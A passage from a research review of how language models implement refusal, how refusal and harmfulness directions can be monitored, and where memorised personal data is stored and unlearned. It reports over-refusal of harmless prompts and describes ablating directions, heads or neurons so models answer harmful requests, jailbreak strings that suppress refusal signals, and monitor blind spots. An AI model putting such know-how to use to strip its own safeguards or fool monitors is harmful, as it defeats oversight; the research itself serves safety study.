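Models also decline requests that are incomplete, exceed their abilities or treat them as human. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, but the direction for incomplete requests was almost perpendicular to one for over-refusal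 (−0.06).

Despite these differences, the directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations. Their test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and Gemma refused half of each without steering. With strong steering along any of the 11 directions, it refused 98 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 88 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. Those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while those from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not human.

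With rates this close to 100 per cent, differences between the directions would be hard to see. But the directions also behaved similarly at lower strengths, except for some of the non-safety ones, which took effect more gradually. Joad and colleagues attribute the similarity to a shared core of features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal. In layer 9 of Gemma, the 11 lists together contained only about 1,400 different features, and 591 of these were on every list. Steering with random features had a much weaker effect.

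Removing directions gave less uniform results. Gemma still refused 0 to 15 per cent of harmful prompts after a safety-related direction was removed, but 34 to 45 per cent when the direction came from a non-safety category. Llama still refused 35 to 64 per cent, whichever direction was removed. Joad and colleagues suspect that Llama has redundant routes to refusal.

However, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) suppressed safety refusals in the same Llama model by removing one direction (*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*), so the choice of prompts or the method of removal probably matters. They tried sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One direction controlled safety refusals about as well as five, and different estimation methods gave distinct directions that worked comparably well.

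Wang and colleagues also told the models to decline everything, including a harmless question about nuclear fission and fusion. Removing the safety direction did little to stop these refusals. Removing five directions estimated specifically for this behaviour also failed, because Llama kept refusing and Qwen's replies became incoherent. Wang and colleagues estimated these five directions from completed replies, whereas they estimated the safety directions from prompts. Completed replies may be a poor place to look for the decision to refuse, so the failure doesn't show that this kind of refusal needs more than five dimensions.

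How well a single direction controls refusal may also depend on training. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), training a model on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and make removing a single one less effective. A model that learns to start every refusal with the same few words may be unusually easy to control along one direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations vary along more directions when a model mistakenly refuses harmless requests than when it refuses harmful ones.

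### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues couldn't tell whether their direction represented harm or refusal, because the two nearly always occurred together in their prompts. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the text that the chat software adds after the instruction.

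At the end of the instruction, the model's activations seem to reflect whether the request is harmful. By the end of the prompt, they seem to reflect whether the model will refuse or answer. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for other answered requests at the second. When it refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for harmless requests at the first position and those for refused requests at the second.

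Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. But adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests, so this test couldn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the typical results with two requests:

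| Request | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (when added) | "No" (when added) |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (when subtracted) | "No" (when added) |

Changing the harmfulness direction reversed the model's assessment of the request. Adding the refusal direction pushed the answer towards "No" in both cases, even when "No" meant that making a bomb was harmless.

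A reader of the online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" is an answer to this question, not a refusal. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that models use to refuse. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two directions differ, but it doesn't show that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

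The angle between the directions seems to depend on the layer. *HARC* (2026) found that they were closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and furthest apart in the late layers, and it found a similar structure in five model families. But in a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanies refusal at every layer.

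Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, argues that removing a direction shows how easily refusal disappears, not what information it depends on. To investigate what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3 7B, first along a single harm direction and then along a wider set of directions for moral content. The wider patch had more effect on the model's judgements of right and wrong but hardly any more on its refusals. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusals responded to broader moral content.

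### Monitoring the refusal direction

A developer could monitor a model by measuring how strongly each request activates the refusal direction. If that direction mainly reflects the coming response, the monitor would mostly indicate what the reply is about to show. It would be least useful for harmful requests that the model wrongly answers, because the refusal signal is weak in those cases. When Arditi and colleagues gave Qwen 1.8B harmful requests with an added string of characters designed to defeat refusal, activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests. A random string of the same length left it high.

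A monitor for harmfulness could catch some of these cases. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its harmfulness signal. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, their monitor for Qwen2 was 75 per cent accurate, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that, in attacks spread over several messages, harmfulness directions also separated cases better than refusal-related directions.

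A monitor that reads the refusal direction could also raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated harm word to the end of prompts that all eight models had answered, and refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. Such a monitor may react to a stray word even when the request hasn't changed. It may also miss harmful tool calls, since a model can refuse in words while making the call.

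*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues had, and found that the identity of that token explained the readings in 71 of 75 training runs. A monitor that appears to detect harm could therefore be partly detecting whether a request ends in a full stop or a question mark. Developers can check for this by testing the monitor on harmful and harmless requests that end in the same token.

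## Which attention heads and neurons produce a refusal?

Some combination of attention heads and neurons must write the refusal direction into the residual stream. Researchers have found a few heads that can start or stop refusals in one model or on one style of request. Larger sets of neurons or layers account for most of the effect across varied requests. So far, refusal seems to depend on many components that can partly replace one another, and nobody has found a small circuit that explains it in general.

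### The first searches

*Refusal mechanisms*, a report published by April 2024 from a Berkeley research programme, tested Llama 2 7B on 32 requests of the form "Tell me how to make a pie", half of which named a harmful object instead. The researchers copied activations from harmful requests into harmless ones and measured how much higher the model scored "Sorry" than "Sure". As expected, copying activations at the object's position affected this difference in early layers. More surprisingly, copying them at a position just after the request, where the chat software starts to mark the end of the user's turn, affected it in layers 5 to 15. After this second change, the model still wrote about pies but declined to explain how to make one and warned that they could be dangerous.

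Most of this signal came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads stood out. When the researchers patched only those six, the model offered to help with the pie but warned against illegal ingredients. When they also doubled the heads' outputs, the model refused. In reply to a reader's question, the researchers said that ablating the six heads on harmful requests did not stop the refusals. The heads are therefore sufficient for a refusal on this kind of request, at least when amplified, but not necessary.

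In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Daniel Tan looked for the whole circuit in a smaller model and called his work "a largely negative result". The undated document, which cites papers from June 2024, was his application to MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. Tan used three pairs of requests that differed only in the last word, such as a plan to start "a gang" or "a business". Patching any single block (the attention half or the MLP half of a layer) had almost no effect on the refusal score.

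Tan gives two reasons why ablating a component can change nothing even if the component contributes to refusal. Many blocks each write a little of the refusal direction, so no single block matters much. Later layers also rebuild the direction after it is removed, which Tan calls self-repair. When he removed the direction at layer 5, it returned to nearly its original strength.

Patching whole groups of blocks had clearer effects and suggested that the model produces a refusal in three stages. MLPs in the early layers process the harmful word at its own position. The middle layers then carry the result to the last position and write the refusal direction there. Finally, the late MLPs turn that direction into the first word of the reply.

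Tan found eight heads, out of 48 in the middle layers, in which the last position attended strongly to the harmful word. Replacing their outputs with those from the harmless requests closed 90 per cent of the gap in the refusal score, and the model answered all three harmful requests. But the same patch did not lower the refusal rate on a larger and more varied set of requests. Tan suspects that these heads matter only when the harmful word comes at the very end.

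Tan doubts that a crisp refusal circuit exists. Three pairs of requests to one small model are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but his last test is a reason to be cautious when searching with a template. The Llama 2 researchers found four refusal heads that recurred when they tried other templates, which is some reassurance.

### Scoring every head

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scored each head by how much the model's next-token probabilities change when they ablate it:

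score = Σ*ₜ* *p*(*t*) · ln(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*))

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability of token *t* in the intact model, and *q*(*t*) is its probability without the head. Suppose the intact model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and ablating a head makes the two equally likely. The head then scores 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It would score the same if the second token were "As" instead of "Sure", even though "As an AI" also begins a refusal. The score alone doesn't distinguish a head that causes refusals from one that affects their wording, so the researchers also generated full replies and counted the harmful ones.

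When Zhou and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring head for each request, the average share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply rose from 4 to 64 per cent in Llama 2 7B. In Vicuna 7B, a model built on the same base, it rose from 27 to 55 per cent. They then looked for heads that matter across requests by measuring how far each ablation shifted the main directions of the last layer's activations. With three such heads ablated, which hold 0.018 per cent of its weights, Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 72 per cent of requests. Ablating more heads lowered that share because the model began to write nonsense.

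Zhou and colleagues also ablated each of the model's 1,024 heads on its own. Ablating most of them had a negligible effect, so the result depends on which head is ablated.

The answer depends heavily on how one ablates a head. Zhou and colleagues used two methods. One forced a head to attend equally to every position up to the current one, so that it copied an average of the text so far. The other left the head's attention alone and shrank its output almost to zero. For the heads chosen across requests, equal attention raised the share of harmful replies by 58 to 72 percentage points, while shrinking the output raised it by at most 3. The top ten heads were also mostly different under the two methods.

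Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads work by picking out the harmful part of a request, and that redundancy can hide the effect of removing a head's output. But a head made to attend equally to every token still adds a vector to the residual stream, perhaps an unusual one, and that vector could itself cause the harmful replies. If removing a head's output changes almost nothing, it is hard to call that head necessary for refusal.

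Zhou and colleagues also replaced the attention weights of Llama 2's chat model with those of its base model, which had not had safety training. The chat model remained nearly as safe. The heads therefore seem to have learned most of what they contribute to refusal before safety training, and the training must have made its main changes elsewhere.

### Neurons that safety training changes

The MLP neurons are the obvious place to look for those changes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma from before and after safety training. They ran both versions on the same text and scored each neuron by the typical difference in its activation:

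change score = √(mean of (*a*before − *a*after)²)

The average covers every token of the replies. The training method only rescaled activations, so each neuron added the same vector *w* in both versions, and only the strength differed.

Chen and colleagues tested the top-ranked neurons by copying their activations from the safer version of the model into the less safe one at each token as it generated replies. Doing this for about 20,000 neurons, or 3 to 6 per cent of the total, recovered over 90 per cent of the safer version's performance. A separate model scored how harmful each reply was, so this figure covers all safer answers, not only refusals. Copying the activations also helped on tests not used to choose the neurons. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it gave Llama 2 about 80 per cent of the improvement from full safety training.

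Copying the same number of random neurons from each layer had no effect. This control is limited because Chen and colleagues had picked the neurons whose activations changed most, and copying those alters the model far more than copying random ones. A fairer comparison would use neurons whose activations changed as much for some other reason.

Chen and colleagues trained models to be helpful instead of safe, and found about 15,000 neurons linked to both safety and helpfulness. Copying these neurons' activations from a helpful model into a safe one made it more helpful and less safe, and copying them the other way did the opposite. Most "safety neurons" therefore affect helpfulness too. The top neurons' output vectors, when read as words, promoted food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets, which revealed no link with safety.

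The version of the study published in 2025, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, again finds that about 5 per cent of neurons are safety neurons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report less than 1 per cent in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. They looked for neurons that are consistently crucial for handling harmful queries, which may not be the ones that training changed most.

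In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei and colleagues (2024) scored weights separately for safety and for general usefulness, then tried to isolate those that mattered only for safety. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, one of Wei's methods changed about 5 per cent of Llama 2's weights and led to harmful replies on 73 per cent of requests. Zhou and colleagues got almost the same effect from three heads, so the size of a "safety region" depends a great deal on the search method.

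### Is a third of the components sparse?

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, counted whole blocks instead of heads or neurons. In each of four open models, they found the layer where removing the refusal direction did most to stop refusals. They then removed the direction from each earlier block's output, before that output joined the residual stream, and looked for the smallest set of blocks from which it had to be removed.

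There are too many possible sets of blocks to test them all, so Siu and colleagues started with every earlier block and repeatedly dropped the one that mattered least, until dropping another would have reduced the effect by more than 5 percentage points. They decided against learning a mask for each block, as SafeSeek does, because the share of harmful replies has no gradient to train on.

The sets they found contain 28 to 48 per cent of the earlier components and keep 88 to 101 per cent of the effect of removing the direction from the residual stream at the chosen layer. As a check, they treated only the components that they had dropped:

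| Model | Components kept | Effect of those kept | Effect of those dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 88% | 2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 11 of 29 | 97% | 3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 101% | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 | 91% | 35% |

Each set contains a third to a half of the components, which is not sparse in the usual sense, though Siu and colleagues call it that. A set of 13 out of 27 is hardly a small circuit. The blocks in each set also account for only 50 to 63 per cent of the refusal direction, and the rest comes from dropped components that each add a little. But a block contains many heads or thousands of neurons, and one important head is enough to put its whole block in the set, so these percentages don't show how many heads or neurons are involved.

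The last column of the table is better evidence that refusal is concentrated. In Gemma and Phi, the dropped components are the majority but have almost no effect. In Qwen3, the dropped components still produce a third of the effect, so that model seems to have substantial backup. A comparison with a random set of 11 blocks would also help.

Siu and colleagues found the same redundancy as Tan. Leaving any single block out of the initial set changed almost nothing. When two blocks were equally dispensable, choosing between them at random led to different sets that worked about equally well. In Qwen3, nine blocks appeared in every set and another eight appeared in only some. Tan describes refusal as densely computed, while Siu and colleagues call it not diffuse, but their measurements are compatible because no single block is essential and some blocks matter much more than others.

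Siu and colleagues also claim that the refusal direction is itself sparse, with about half its entries carrying most of its effect. This is much less informative than their first claim. They kept the largest entries until these made up 95 per cent of the direction's squared length, which took 51 to 54 per cent of the entries, but a random direction with normally distributed entries would need about 55 per cent. Their control randomly rotated the direction but not the activations, which amounts to testing a random direction. Such a direction would be expected to fail whether or not the smaller entries were removed.

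The choice of blocks does have a practical benefit. In Phi-4 Mini, removing the direction from every earlier block lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 22 percentage points. Removing it from only the chosen blocks, and only along the larger entries, lowered the score by 2 points.

### How one feature spoils an answer

Identifying the heads and blocks involved in refusal does not explain how a sign of harm changes the response. The most detailed account so far comes from Anthropic and concerns a model that gives wrong answers instead of refusing in words. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when a statement of harmful intent was placed before each question. This is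 about what guessing would give, whereas always picking the wrong answer would give zero, which suggests that the statement disrupts the choice without reversing it.

The model still seemed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A feature that marks correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93 per cent of the questions. Certain attention heads normally copy the right answer forward, but with the harmful statement present they often attended to the wrong one. The error did not come from a late layer swapping the answers after the model had selected one.

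To explain why, Goel and colleagues examined how the heads decide where to attend. A head computes a "query" vector *q* from the current position *i* and a "key" vector *k* from each earlier position *j*. It multiplies them to get a score:

score of position *j* = *qᵢ* · *kⱼ*

The higher the score, the larger the share A*ᵢⱼ* that the head takes from that position. Both vectors are roughly sums of contributions from active features, so the score splits into one term for each pair of a feature at the current position and a feature at the earlier position.

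For an ordinary question, a feature at the current position represents the need to pick an answer. It interacts with the "correct answer" feature on the right option and raises that option's attention score. When the prompt states harmful intent, a feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect" also becomes active at the current position. In ordinary conversations, this feature is active when Claude detects harm and offers an alternative. Here, it interacts with harm-detecting features on the options and lowers those options' scores. It barely interacts with the "correct answer" feature, so an option loses attention because it looks harmful, whether or not it is right.

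Suppose the first pair adds 3 to the right option's score and 1 to the wrong option's. If the right option looks much more harmful, the second pair might subtract 2.5 from its score and only 0.2 from the other. The totals are then 0.5 and 0.8, so the head copies the wrong answer. Without the "refuse and redirect" feature, the totals would be 3 and 1.

Suppressing that feature in Claude restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Goel and colleagues got the same result when they suppressed it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads, which links the effect to attention. This is stronger evidence than most ablations provide, because general damage to a network is unlikely to make its answers more accurate.

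The harm-detecting half of the mechanism is less clear. Strengthening a harm-detecting feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent, but suppressing it on the right option did not reliably raise accuracy. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may detect harm through many features spread over several layers. They also found that "refuse and redirect" interacts with parts of the activations that their features did not capture.

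They present the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and an artificial task. The mechanism may be more general, since a feature for lists of medical symptoms interacts with "refuse and redirect" in the same negative way, and Claude tends to respond to such lists by referring the user to a doctor. The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements, so the behaviour appeared only after further training.

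### Detecting harm and writing the refusal

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) searched separately for heads that detect harm and heads that produce refusals in six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model". In detection heads, the last position attends more to this word when it is harmful. Refusal heads have the outputs that point most strongly along a refusal direction, which the researchers calculated from the model's replies. They also used this direction to choose safety neurons, so their selection of both refusal heads and safety neurons may partly reflect the wording of refusals.

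To test whether the detection heads influence the refusal heads, Chu and colleagues copied only the detection heads' outputs between paired prompts. In five models, copying from the harmless prompt into the harmful one removed 20 to 35 per cent of the difference in the refusal heads' outputs. Copying from the harmful prompt into the harmless one produced 39 to 71 per cent of it. The detection heads therefore influence the refusal heads, but much of the signal reaches the refusal heads by other routes. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were only 1 and 18 per cent.

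The detection heads also seem to respond specifically to harm. In the three models Chu and colleagues checked, the heads' signal was about three to four times as strong on harmful requests as on harmless ones written to look harmful. It was weaker still on difficult mathematics problems, so the heads don't simply react to hard or unusual input.

Chu and colleagues then strengthened the components by doubling the outputs of the top 3 per cent of detection and refusal heads and, in some models, multiplying those of the top 1 per cent of safety neurons by 1.5. They tested the edited models with strings of characters optimised to defeat refusal, and optimised new strings against each edited model. The average share of safe replies rose from 43 to about 70 per cent. It rose from 30 to 70 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 10 to 18 per cent in Guanaco 7B. These test requests were not built from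 the one-word pairs, so the components, unlike Tan's eight heads, matter beyond the template used to identify them.

Some of the gain comes from the models refusing all kinds of prompts more often. On 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusals increased in five of the six models, and in Mistral 7B they rose from 32 to 48 per cent. Accuracy on four general tests fell by an average of only 1.7 percentage points, but Llama 2 became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

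Amplifying detection and refusal heads too much can eliminate the safety gain. When Chu and colleagues doubled the outputs of the top 5 per cent of these heads in Llama 3, 99 per cent of its replies under attack were safe, but the share fell to 1 per cent when they quadrupled the outputs.

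## Where is memorised personal data stored, and does editing those parts erase it?

A model can work out whether to refuse from the words of a request, but it can reliably give out a stranger's telephone number only if its weights hold that number in some form. Researchers have searched for memorised data in neurons, attention heads and the connections between components, and leaks usually fall when they switch off the parts they find. In several recent tests, however, models that had stopped repeating personal details began to do so again after a little further training. (Secrets that a user mentions in conversation are a separate problem.)

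### How models memorise, and how researchers measure leaks

Training raises the probability the model gives to each token in the training text. General patterns can predict most text, but not the last four digits of a telephone number. The model has to store something specific to that text to get those digits right.

One measure of how well it has done so is exposure, which compares the true value with every other value it could have had:

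exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

Four unknown digits allow 10,000 values. The true value's exposure is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3, if the model gives it the highest probability, and 6.6 if it ranks hundredth. Exposure falls by one point each time the true value's rank number doubles.

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) used this measure on models trained on staff emails from Enron, a failed US energy company, that a regulator had made public. Telephone numbers that occurred at least ten times in the emails had an average exposure of 23.2, compared with 8.9 for rarer ones. Larger models also memorised more, with an average exposure of 5.1 in the smallest of three models and 18.1 in the largest.

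For names and other details that take several tokens, researchers often use the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/rank over the tokens. If the model ranks the first token of a two-token name first and the second fourth, the score is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. A more direct test is to let the model write freely and look for personal details in the output. Recall is the share of the details in the training data that appear in the output, and precision is the share of the details in the output that came from the training data.

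Researchers usually measure the damage an edit does to a model by the rise in perplexity, which reflects how uncertain the model is when predicting ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

### Privacy neurons

Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that contribute to memorised details in BERT-base, a small model from 2018 that fills in missing words. They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value β in 20 equal steps, and at each step they measured how fast the probability *P* of the private text changed with the activation *a*:

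attribution = β · (average of ∂*P*/∂*a* over the 20 steps)

Averaging helps when a single gradient would be misleading. For example, a neuron's activation may be 5 when later layers stop responding to increases above 2. The gradient at 5 is then zero, even though the neuron has an effect. Eight of the 20 steps lie at or below 2. If the gradient is 1 at those steps and zero at the rest, the attribution is 5 × 8/20 = 2, which matches the neuron's real effect.

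For 20 memorised telephone numbers, Wu and colleagues set the 200 highest-scoring neurons to zero, about 0.5 per cent of the total. Average exposure fell from 15.7 to 9.8, so a typical number ranked about 60 times lower than before, while perplexity rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. But the edited model retained a good deal of information about the numbers, since exposure was only 1.6 in a copy of BERT that had never seen the emails.

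Three further results cast doubt on whether these neurons stored the numbers. Switching off 200 random neurons lowered exposure by about 3 points, more than half of the original effect, so much of the benefit did not depend on choosing the right neurons. The edit's effect also depended on the prompt's wording. With "Contact me at", the phrase used in the training emails, exposure fell from 12.5 to 9.8, but with "You can call me at" it fell only from 13.0 to 12.8. The edit seems to have weakened the link between one phrase and the numbers while leaving other routes to them open. Finally, when Wu and colleagues tried to remove 1,000 numbers at once by switching off 2,000 neurons, exposure hardly changed (8.3 to 8.0), while perplexity rose to 3.81.

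Their results for names are hard to interpret. They report that the mean reciprocal rank fell from 1.21 to 1.15, but by their own formula it can't exceed 1.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, searched for a set of neurons at once. They trained a mask for each neuron to make personal details less likely while preserving the model's predictions of other text, with a penalty for every neuron switched off. They tested the 125-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of GPT-Neo, an open model. In the larger version, the share of personal tokens from the Enron emails that the model predicted correctly fell from 52 to 18 per cent, and the share for general text fell from 67 to 63 per cent. On judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, the share fell from 63 to 20 per cent for personal tokens and from 80 to 75 per cent for general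 text.

Removing nearly all the details memorised from the court judgments required switching off about 3.5 per cent of the neurons. Predictions of other text began to get worse once more than 2 per cent were off, so some of these neurons must serve other purposes too. Chen and colleagues also found largely the same neurons for two separate samples of dates, but less overlap between the neurons for dates and those for names. They take this as evidence that the neurons are specific to a category of personal data. If so, the date neurons may help the model produce dates in general instead of storing any one person's date, and switching them off would suppress the whole category.

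Both studies used English text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025), Dong, Yang and colleagues asked whether an edit made in English also protects the data in other languages. They fine-tuned two Llama models and one Qwen model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on synthetic English texts containing names, jobs, telephone numbers and email addresses. The models also gave out these details in Spanish, French, German, Japanese and Chinese. Editing neurons with the DEPN method reduced the mean reciprocal rank by 23 per cent in English but by only 10 to 14 per cent in the other languages.

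Dong and colleagues therefore ran the attribution separately in each language. They called neurons that scored highly in all six languages "privacy-universal" and the rest language-specific. Switching off the universal neurons had the largest effect. Switching off those specific to the question's language also helped noticeably, but switching off those specific to other languages made little difference. With both kinds switched off, the mean reciprocal rank averaged over the six languages fell from about 0.6 to between 0.43 and 0.47, and perplexity rose by 4 to 12 per cent. The method and DEPN gave similar results in English, so most of the improvement over DEPN came in the other five languages.

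With a score of 0.43, many of the right tokens are still near the top of the model's list. The neurons also probably help to express the data more than they store it. Using the logit lens, Dong and colleagues found that the private tokens started to be readable about halfway through the Llama models and somewhat later in Qwen. Activations for English and translated questions were also most alike at about that depth. But the neurons they identified were mostly in the last layers, where the model may already have retrieved the answer and be putting it into a particular language.

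### Circuits for names, places and race

In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) edited connections instead of neurons. A connection carries one component's output through the residual stream to a later component, so a researcher can cut one connection and leave the component's others intact. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned six models (three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and two small Qwen3 models) on the European court judgments. They made 1,000 pairs of prompts each for names, locations and race by swapping one detail for another of the same kind, such as "Berlin" for "New York". They used a gradient-based version of activation patching to score every connection by how much it contributed to predicting the right detail.

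The circuits for the three kinds of personal data used many of the same components. In Qwen3 1.7B, for example, the circuits for location and race shared 96 per cent of their components but only 49 per cent of their connections. Across the models, any two circuits shared between 23 and 50 per cent of their connections. Hughes and colleagues think this overlap explains why editing neurons to protect one kind of data has sometimes increased leaks of another.

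They then ablated the connections that ranked in the top 1 or 5 per cent of all three circuits. To measure leaks, they had each model write 10,000 passages from an empty prompt, and ignored any detail the model had already produced before fine-tuning. In GPT-2 Medium, recall fell from 8.5 to 1.2 per cent while perplexity rose from about 9 to 10. In Llama 3.2 1B, precision fell from 60 to 0.5 per cent. Across the models, recall fell by 80 to 86 per cent according to the results section, but by "up to 65%" according to the abstract.

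Hughes and colleagues also combined the edit with differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit how much a model can learn from any one example. Recall fell below 1 per cent in all the models, but perplexity rose much more. In Llama it reached 32, compared with 27 under differential privacy alone. GPT-2 Large then produced very few personal details, but about 80 per cent of them were real.

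Hughes and colleagues conclude that leaks depend on identifiable connections. Their results support this but don't show that the data is stored in those connections. The edit targets only connections common to names, locations and race, which the model could be using to recall any specific detail. Perplexity might not reveal damage to this general recall, because names and places make up a small part of a judgment. Hughes and colleagues also don't report testing whether the details return after further training.

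### Suppression and erasure

A model that no longer gives out a telephone number may have lost it, or may still store it in a form that ordinary questions don't bring out. The standard for erasure is a model retrained from scratch without the data. If any test extracts more of the data from the edited model than from the retrained one, the edited model still contains some of it.

Finding out whether an edit reached the right place is harder, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact, and the results so far conflict. By the end of training, about 80 per cent of the neurons that Wu and colleagues found were in BERT's deepest layers. Chen and colleagues found theirs spread almost evenly over all layers, mostly in the MLP blocks. Hughes and colleagues mapped attention heads, and the layers containing the most influential heads varied between models. The studies used different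 models and data, but they also searched in different ways. DEPN scored only feed-forward neurons, so it could not have found a telephone number stored in an attention head.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one method for locating memorised data against another is circular. If a researcher treats the neurons with the highest attribution scores as the true location, a second method will score well whenever it agrees with attribution, even if both are wrong. The paper also cites evidence that attribution picks largely the same neurons for different memorised passages, which makes it a poor guide to where any one passage is stored. A successful edit does not prove that the data was stored where the edit was made, since edits can also work elsewhere.

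### Planting data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues avoided this circularity by choosing where the data would be stored before the model saw it. They used two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, and 1,200 synthetic personal profiles with email addresses, telephone numbers and other details. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group a random, non-overlapping 5 per cent of the eligible weights, which excluded the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers.

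They then continued training on a mixture of ordinary text, documents about these people, and questions and answers about them. For text about a person in group *g*, the training step for each weight θ*ᵢ* was

change in θ*ᵢ* = −(step size) × *mᵢ* × (gradient for θ*ᵢ*)

Here *mᵢ* is 1 if the weight belongs to group *g*'s slice and 0 otherwise, so the text could update only that slice. Ordinary text updated all the weights, which kept the model's general abilities close to their original level.

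Next, Boglioni and colleagues used 150 of the profiles to train the models to answer questions about personal details, changing only the last two layers to avoid disturbing the slices. They kept only the details that each model could now recall. For each of four kinds of detail (email address, birth city, telephone number and driver's licence), they picked 100 people from three of the groups for the model to forget and 100 from the other three for it to remember.

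They used this setup to test methods for removing data, called machine unlearning. AlphaEdit changes a few feed-forward matrices in the early and middle layers and is designed to leave other facts unaffected. MemFlex selects parts of the network where the gradients for the data to forget and the data to keep point in different directions. SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely, without locating the data.

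Localisation precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the slices to be forgotten shows stronger signs of removal than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. Perfect targeting scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of measuring removal, such as how far a weight moved or whether it moved back towards its value before the profiles were added, and reported the best result for each method. Across both models and all four kinds of detail, AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.50, and SimNPO scored between 0.51 and 0.52.

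These scores are a poor guide to how well the methods changed the output. In the 1B model, SimNPO cut the share of email tokens that the model reproduced correctly to 18 per cent and left recall of the other people's details intact. MemFlex cut it to 37 per cent and AlphaEdit to 63 per cent. In the 7B model, SimNPO did well on the same measure, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 25 to 31 percentage points.

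Boglioni and colleagues also gave a simple removal method the true location of the data and let it change only those weights. Its precision was about 0.91. Afterwards, only 1.6 per cent of email tokens were still correct in either model. The method preserved the details of the people to be remembered, and scores on the knowledge test changed by less than 2 points.

To test whether the details would resurface, Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models further on other people's data and then questioned them repeatedly. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the method that used the data's true location. The pattern was less clear for other details. SimNPO did as well as that method on telephone and licence numbers, and the 7B model leaked no telephone numbers after MemFlex. Details generally resurfaced less often in the 7B model,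 but the researchers can't say whether the edits erased more from it or their test was too weak for a model of that size.

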